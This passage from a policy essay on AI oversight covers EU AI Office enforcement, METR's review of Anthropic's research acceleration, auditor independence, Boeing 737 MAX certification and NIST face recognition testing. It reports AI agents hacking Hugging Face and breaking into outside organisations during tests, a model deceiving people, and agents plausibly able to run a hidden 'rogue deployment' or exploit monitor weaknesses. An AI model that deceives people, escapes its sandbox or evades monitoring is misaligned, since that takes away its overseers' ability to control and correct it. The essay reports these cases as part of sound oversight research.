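Even before August, the prospect of enforcement gave the Commission some leverage. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet offered access to Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After months of requests, Anthropic agreed in June to provide it.

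The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, and covered safety, security and copyright. Virkkunen said the Office had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

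The Office had more pressing questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organisations during tests. On 11 September Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026). By November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

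On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A case could fail on legal grounds because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the amended text, which keeps that exemption. Lawyers have argued that it covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The exemption doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape. The Commission has a better argument if a model was already on sale in the EU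 when it misbehaved. It could also argue that the escapes show the companies poorly assessed the risks of models that later went on sale.

The same limit affects the Office's access to models. Its legal powers are strongest once a model is on the European market, but a warning would be more useful a month earlier. The Office would have had difficulty demanding access to Mythos 5.1, for example, because it was not on sale in Europe.

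### Can legal power make up for a lack of skill?

A regulator could leave the testing to companies and punish them for false answers. Tax authorities partly work this way, and companies know their own models best. The threat of a fine should work reasonably well for questions of fact, such as how many times an agent escaped or whether a test machine had internet access. A whistleblower could later expose a false answer, and the Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

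Penalties for false information work much less well for test results, which depend on how hard the tester tried. A company that gave its model a small token budget could truthfully report a score far below what the model can do. The Office couldn't punish the company for lying, and only someone who understood elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, would know to ask for a larger budget. Even demanding access takes expertise, because the Commission's decision has to specify which parts of the model it wants to access and by what technical means.

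AISI has technical skill but no legal power to make a lab show how much AI is speeding up its research. The Office could demand records of this if they bear on a serious risk from a model sold in Europe. It would then need researchers who could judge whether the records support the company's account, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

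## Private and nonprofit AI evaluators

The EU AI Office hires private evaluators because it can't employ every specialist it needs. Some of these evaluators see more of an AI company than public institutes do. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its own research, which no public institute is known to have done. If donors fund such work and companies allow it, a government might wonder why it needs its own testers.

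### Who they are and who pays them

METR studies whether AI agents could do serious harm by acting on their own. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is almost five times the US centre's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. METR also accepts free tokens and access to models from developers.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in the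 system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents after spending three weeks attacking it.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether AI models deceive the people who use them. Its funding has come from grants and paid contracts. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version.

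Epoch AI mostly works from outside the AI companies, tracking trends in the field and running benchmarks, though it sometimes tests models before release. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, after OpenAI had announced an impressive score on it. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems, but outsiders could not verify this.

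Developers usually pay commercial testers such as Irregular and Gray Swan directly. Large consultancies have also entered the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but one of its business groups helps clients adopt Claude, which gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

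### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment.

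Anthropic also provided measurements from different stages of training and its forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

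The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, much as the US centre combines its tests. METR divided the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 by the rate before it. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with earlier |
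|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty varies produced the wider range in the second row, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. METR's overall judgement rests partly on other evidence, and the team was not unanimous.

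METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. If a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for training runs, making the coding 12 times faster cuts the total to 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its former time, so the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

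### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could say where Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow the company down.

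Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible for a list of which training methods worked best. But readers need the evidence on bottlenecks to judge whether the acceleration will continue, and they have to rely on METR's account of it. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

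### METR's criticism of the company's own reports

METR had already criticized Anthropic's account of this risk in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It judged that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

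In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

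The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the review.

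METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It had already warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold. METR may have hastened the announcement, but the filing doesn't prove that it did.

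### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR shares a building with some AI company staff and has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and theirs. Gyges argues that many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

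Gyges wrote before METR published its November findings, in which METR showed independence by contradicting Anthropic's public wording and drawing attention to the redactions. The point about authority still holds, because METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. METR also became more closely involved with Anthropic in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions.

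### What a public institute could have learned

Without the internal data, an institute could have made roughly the same estimate as outsiders. Epoch AI examined four public measures of capability and found acceleration in three, mainly in programming and mathematics. But public data leave out the models that companies use internally. METR's data included those models, which made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

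If Anthropic had agreed, AISI could have provided evidence METR lacked by testing the models itself. It could have run an unreleased model, without safeguards, on a set of research tasks to check whether the company's scores were accurate.

If the EU AI Office had used its legal powers to demand the records, Anthropic could not simply have dropped a check partway through. The Office could also have asked OpenAI and Google for the same figures, to find out why the estimate for all developers was lower than the one for Anthropic. European law protects trade secrets, so the public might have seen no more evidence than METR was able to publish. But other officials could have examined the records, and so could judges if the company appealed.

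Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the documents to people the company didn't choose. Congress would then need somebody to interpret them, and METR found that even Anthropic's researchers were unsure what some of the evidence meant.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

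The tasks in each new set therefore have to be much longer than those in the last, and people have to do them first to establish how long they take. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 40 hours, the work takes 4,000 hours in total, or about two years full-time for one person. The tasks could become too easy for the models before the specialists finish.

Even then, the horizon is approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

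The tasks also had to have answers that a computer could check. METR has now added some tasks that require judgement, which Newsroom America describes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts have to grade this kind of work by hand, and they may disagree.

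A long time horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon that forecasters had extrapolated from other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those based on the companies' records. METR didn't make those extrapolations, and tasks at work depend more on context than tasks in a test. But the gap is too large for the horizon alone to be a reliable basis for predicting when AI will take over research.

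These problems favour evaluators with access to company records and the money to pay experts. METR currently has both. Public institutes in different countries could at least share the cost by using the same timed tasks, if they kept the tasks secret.

### What public and private evaluators get from each other

METR used to build its own testing software, Vivaria, but has moved to AISI's free Inspect. AISI reports hacking ability as a time horizon, the kind of measure METR made popular, and planned to have METR review its July incident. METR also gives technical help to the EU AI Office and belongs to a consortium that NIST set up. Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US centre, founded the research nonprofit where METR began.

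Governments also have more experience protecting secrets than private testers do. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security. But its staff have seen confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models, which makes METR a more attractive target.

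### The proposal for licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy the services of licensed private regulators. Governments would set the results the regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and each company would choose its own regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the results.

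The draft Great American AI Act would apply a version of this idea through licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have given developers certified under a similar scheme some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to take part, but it could also have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation from a developer that had been carelessly certified.

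The arguments for licensed verifiers are mostly practical. Fees from AI companies could pay salaries that a civil service can't match, and a private firm can hire a specialist in a week. A verifier could also work across borders. If Britain had recognized an American verifier, that firm could have tested Mythos 5.1 for British officials in September without the model leaving the United States. The White House might have objected to that arrangement too.

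It is hard to know whether a verifier is any good. A government can count car crashes and compare insurers' records, but a disaster caused by AI might happen once or never, so a lax verifier and a careful one could have identical records for years. To tell them apart, officials would have to retest some of the models, which requires the kind of staff a public institute has.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

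A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. The history of bond ratings provides evidence of this. Until 1974, the ratings agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the bonds' issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while investors paid, and that the difference disappeared once it too charged issuers. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had most to gain from leniency, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

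According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Fees don't explain the whole failure, because bad models and a collapse in house prices also contributed.

Defenders of the system reply that an auditor's business depends on its reputation. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, did collapse after it approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, but by then Enron's investors had lost their money. Reputation may restrain AI verifiers even less, because a verifier would have only a handful of large customers and could hardly afford to lose one.

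METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations, but it still needs companies to grant it access. A verifier with a legal right of access and guaranteed income would be freer to criticize companies than METR is, even if its funding ultimately came from them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that approach on pollution. Factories there hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory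 complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The United States adopted different remedies for financial auditors after Enron. A 2002 law banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Without inspections, few investors would have known about the problem.

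A government could charge each AI developer a fee, assign it a verifier and forbid the verifier to sell that developer anything else. Random assignment is harder than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model and many of them have already worked for the developers. The public institute would rerun a sample of each verifier's tests, as the EU AI Office needs to do with its contractors. This would take far fewer people than testing every model from scratch, but the institute's testers would have to be at least as good as the verifiers at eliciting a model's abilities.

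## Aircraft certification and face recognition testing

Auditors can be lenient when the company they check also pays them. In American aircraft certification, the ties are even closer, because the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new American aircraft design, relied on this arrangement when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing all 346 people on board. By contrast, a small team at NIST, the US standards agency, has long tested developers' face recognition software itself, running it on photographs that the developers never see.

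### How the FAA delegates its work

A manufacturer has to show that a design meets the FAA's safety standards, and someone acting for the FAA has to agree. That person can be one of the manufacturer's own employees. For example, a Boeing engineer might test a new cargo door and report that it meets the standard. A second Boeing engineer, acting for the FAA, then reads the report and approves it. The FAA may or may not review that approval later.

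Congress allows the FAA to delegate work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 the FAA set up the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, which covers whole companies. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to put the FAA's interests first.

The FAA delegates certification work mainly because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than outsiders do, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. The FAA meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk work so that its own engineers could concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety. By 2018, four American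 manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA at first kept most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, delegating 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The delegated tasks included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered the software later involved in both crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

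### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the stabilizer on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots corrected it.

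That happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff in March 2019.

Boeing had an early warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

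In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, emphasizing that it was "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 of the aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each one if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

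Boeing later replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name and had called it new. MCAS was also technically part of the speed trim system. The House committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence from regulators, so the dispute is about how clearly Boeing explained it. A review by an international group of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The reviewers thought the agency's technical staff would probably have demanded a separate study of how MCAS used the stabilizer if they had fully understood the software. The FAA's poor internal communication was therefore partly to blame.

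In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed, so the FAA had no new analysis to review. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

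Boeing's engineers had noticed some of the danger. In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. This seriously weakens the argument that manufacturers' employees make good inspectors because they know the product. Boeing's representatives knew the product, but they worked for a company that had reasons to ignore their concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

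### What the inquiries found

The House report, written by Democratic staff, accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning that it had come to serve the industry it was supposed to police. As evidence beyond MCAS, the report describes how FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. It also cites a 2020 survey of FAA staff in which 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

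The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, reached similar conclusions in milder language in 2021. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's arrangements did not give its representatives enough independence. The FAA had come close to being a pass-through on this software, meaning a public body that repeats a company's own judgement with little checking.

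The watchdog also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than a violation, which an agency can punish, because the rules themselves allowed a dangerous design through.

The problem remained when the FAA ran a test itself. While the 737 MAX was grounded, the agency used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. Boeing staff had coached the pilots on how to respond. Pilots react faster when they know what is about to go wrong, so the results were a poor guide to how they would react in a real emergency.

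### Could the FAA do the work itself?

The best argument for delegation is that no agency could hire enough people to do the work itself. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, while roughly 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the agency's behalf. To take that work back, the FAA would have to recruit hundreds of specialists at government salaries, many of them from Boeing, and they would still have to ask Boeing how its systems worked.

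Delegation also had a good record before the crashes. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on about 10 million flights a year. This is strong evidence that manufacturers' employees can check most of an aircraft safely, but weaker evidence about new software, since most of those flights were on older, proven designs.

The FAA could have delegated review of the cargo doors and still examined MCAS closely. But it first had to know which parts were new and dangerous, and for that it relied on Boeing's descriptions. The 737 MAX was also the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and the watchdog found that the agency's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old models.

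Europe's code of practice for AI has a similar weakness, because the developer is the first to judge whether a new model is safe enough to skip outside evaluation.

Reviewing the representatives' work afterward was no substitute. In 2015 the watchdog found that the FAA's checks on companies with delegated powers often turned up minor issues, such as paperwork errors, instead of problems that could bring down an aircraft. An overstretched inspector can find paperwork errors much faster than flawed assumptions about how pilots behave.

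### The 2020 law and delegation in 2026

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It also limits how far the FAA can delegate critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine companies that pressure these employees.

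These changes address what went wrong with MCAS, but the representatives still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced interference by reorganizing its unit, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through pay or the order of layoffs.

The FAA also took back some of the final checks on finished aircraft. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, separate from approval of the design, before an airline can fly it. The agency stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported similar findings about production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing.

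This was a sensible experiment, because two sets of inspectors checked aircraft from the same production lines. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results, and may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. The experiment also did not test whether Boeing's employees can judge a new design.

The FAA now does more of the critical work of reviewing aircraft designs itself. When it approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). The review took almost a decade, although part of that time went on solving technical problems with the aircraft.

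The agency continues to delegate certification work. It renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in May 2025 and later that year expanded the programme to cover some certification of pilots and other aviation workers, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association. The watchdog still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft to address new technology.

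### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's method for testing face recognition software is much simpler. A developer anywhere in the world can submit its software for free after signing an agreement that lets NIST publish the results. NIST runs the software on photographs from government records, which it doesn't let developers train on, and publishes the scores under the developer's name.

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. To compare two photographs, it measures how similar their lists are and gives the pair a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person. It can make two kinds of error:

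false match rate = pairs of different people at or above the threshold / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person below the threshold / all pairs of the same person

A false match, or false positive, could let a stranger unlock your phone. A false non-match, or false negative, would lock you out, though you could usually try again. A false match in a police database search is more serious, because it could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

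A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone. Suppose a border agency picks a threshold at which 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people match in one group of travellers. If false matches are 100 times as common in another group, 1 in 100 pairs will match there. Many academic studies don't detect this difference because they adjust the threshold to keep the false match rate constant and compare only false non-matches. To detect it, a tester has to keep the threshold fixed and report both error rates for each group.

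### The 2019 demographic study

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how much these errors varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms, mostly commercial, from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications, and American border crossings.

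The largest differences were in false positives, which many of the algorithms produced 10 to more than 100 times as often for some groups as for others. In the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from East Asia, East Africa and West Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

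False negative rates usually varied between groups by less than a factor of three. They varied more between algorithms, with overall rates ranging from below 0.5% to above 10%. Photograph quality also mattered. People born in Africa and the Caribbean had more false negatives in the border photographs, which officers take quickly and in poor conditions, but Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots.

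Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training explain part of the problem. NIST did not examine the training data or try to establish causes, so this is a plausible guess.

NIST could detect no difference in false positives between demographic groups when it tested a few developers' software for searching databases. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that this casts doubt on claims of inherent bias. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but it is right on this point, since a flaw that some developers have avoided can't be inherent. However, the result doesn't help someone whose local police bought a different algorithm. NIST published more than 1,200 pages of charts, mostly one for each algorithm, and refused to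 average across them because a customer normally uses only one.

No developer could easily have done this study, because it required competitors' software and millions of government photographs labelled with age, sex and origin. A company that found a hundredfold difference in its own product would also have had little reason to publish it.

What NIST measures also affects what developers work on. NIST had been giving developers data on demographic differences since 2017, but acknowledged that its tests mainly encouraged them to reduce false negatives overall. It therefore planned to start reporting results in a way that would encourage them to equalize false positive rates across demographic groups.

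### The programme since 2019, and its limits

NIST has since split the programme into one set of tests for recognizing people and another for tasks such as estimating age or detecting altered photographs. Developers can enter most of the main tests at any time, but no more than once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025). This limit also helps prevent developers from learning a lot about the hidden photographs by submitting a new version every day and tracking changes in their scores.

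In August 2025 NIST suspended the tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update. NIST was publishing results again by January 2026, when its *FATE MORPH* added one for the German company secunet. In August the French company Idemia advertised that it had come first in most scenarios in a recent NIST test, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). Companies use these scores in marketing, as AI developers do with government testing, but NIST also publishes their rivals' scores, so customers can check the claims.

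The tests may also have helped the technology improve. An HSToday article about the Department of Homeland Security's identity tests noted that face recognition had done better than other technologies, and suggested decades of independent government testing as one reason. Face recognition also benefited from better neural networks and huge collections of photographs, so it is hard to know how much NIST's tests contributed.

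In their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues did not use surveillance video or pictures from the internet, or examine how people interact with cameras. They tested prototype algorithms, which may differ from the products on sale. NIST has no power to keep a bad product off the market, and a developer that expects to do badly can choose not to take part.

A few weeks after the study came out, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Software had flagged his driving licence photo as a possible match for a blurry image from a shop's security camera, the kind of image the study had left out. In such searches the software always returns a list of candidates, even if the right person isn't in the database, so avoiding a mistake depends heavily on the officers who review the list. NIST had published a clear warning about false matches but couldn't make the police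 act on it. Detroit adopted stricter rules in 2024 as part of a settlement with Williams.

### Who controls the test

| | 737 MAX certification | NIST face recognition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the test | The FAA set the standards, but Boeing held most of the data and analysis | NIST holds the photographs and the answers |
| Who runs it | Mostly Boeing employees | NIST |
| Who may publish | Boeing's safety analyses were confidential | NIST, under an agreement signed before the test |
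| Power to block a product | Yes | No |

The FAA had far more legal power than NIST, but when it approved the 737 MAX it knew less about MCAS than NIST knew about any algorithm it tested. Boeing held much of the information that would have alarmed the FAA. But better information alone was not enough to make the FAA ground the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the agency knew about MCAS and its redesign, and in late 2018 its own risk analysis estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. It still let the aircraft fly until March 2019, and grounded it three days after the second crash. NIST has no power to take an algorithm out of use, but its results don't depend on how favorably a developer describes the software.

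The agreement to publish matters almost as much as the secret photographs. Developers have to accept publication before they know their scores, so they can't withdraw an embarrassing result. Anthropic, by contrast, could redact METR's report on its research after reading the findings.

NIST's job is also much easier than the FAA's. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can mark millions of answers. An aircraft has to meet thousands of different requirements, and many depend on judgement. Secret tests couldn't replace all of the FAA's checks, but the FAA could use them for the most dangerous failures. For example, it could put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and make a system fail without warning. A few such sessions might have shown that Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times was wrong, provided the FAA had known enough about MCAS to simulate it properly.

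Frontier AI models are harder to test the way NIST tests face recognition software, which is small enough to run on an ordinary server and which developers are willing to hand over. A frontier model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and need expensive specialized chips to run, and companies are reluctant to share them. NIST's AI centre can keep its tests secret when it runs open-weight models on its own servers, but to test a closed model it usually has to send the questions to the company.

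Secret AI tests also stop being useful sooner than face recognition tests. NIST can use the same photographs for years because even good algorithms make measurable errors over millions of comparisons. AISI's Zero Energy hacking test soon became too easy for the best models.

Face recognition companies also want high scores, because governments buy accurate software. NIST can therefore run each algorithm as submitted and trust that the developer has tried to make it perform well. But an AI company may prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon, since a high score could delay the launch, so an institute has to elicit the model's best performance itself.

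## How far the weather comparison holds and what a public institute can produce

The table applies the four tests of relevance to the main cases. METR stands for the private evaluators.

| Body | Sees the system? | Tests independently? | Adds something? | Influences decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | Yes, with recent gaps in its balloon data | Yes, with its own models | Free data and official warnings, but its global model trails ECMWF's | Yes, people act on its warnings |
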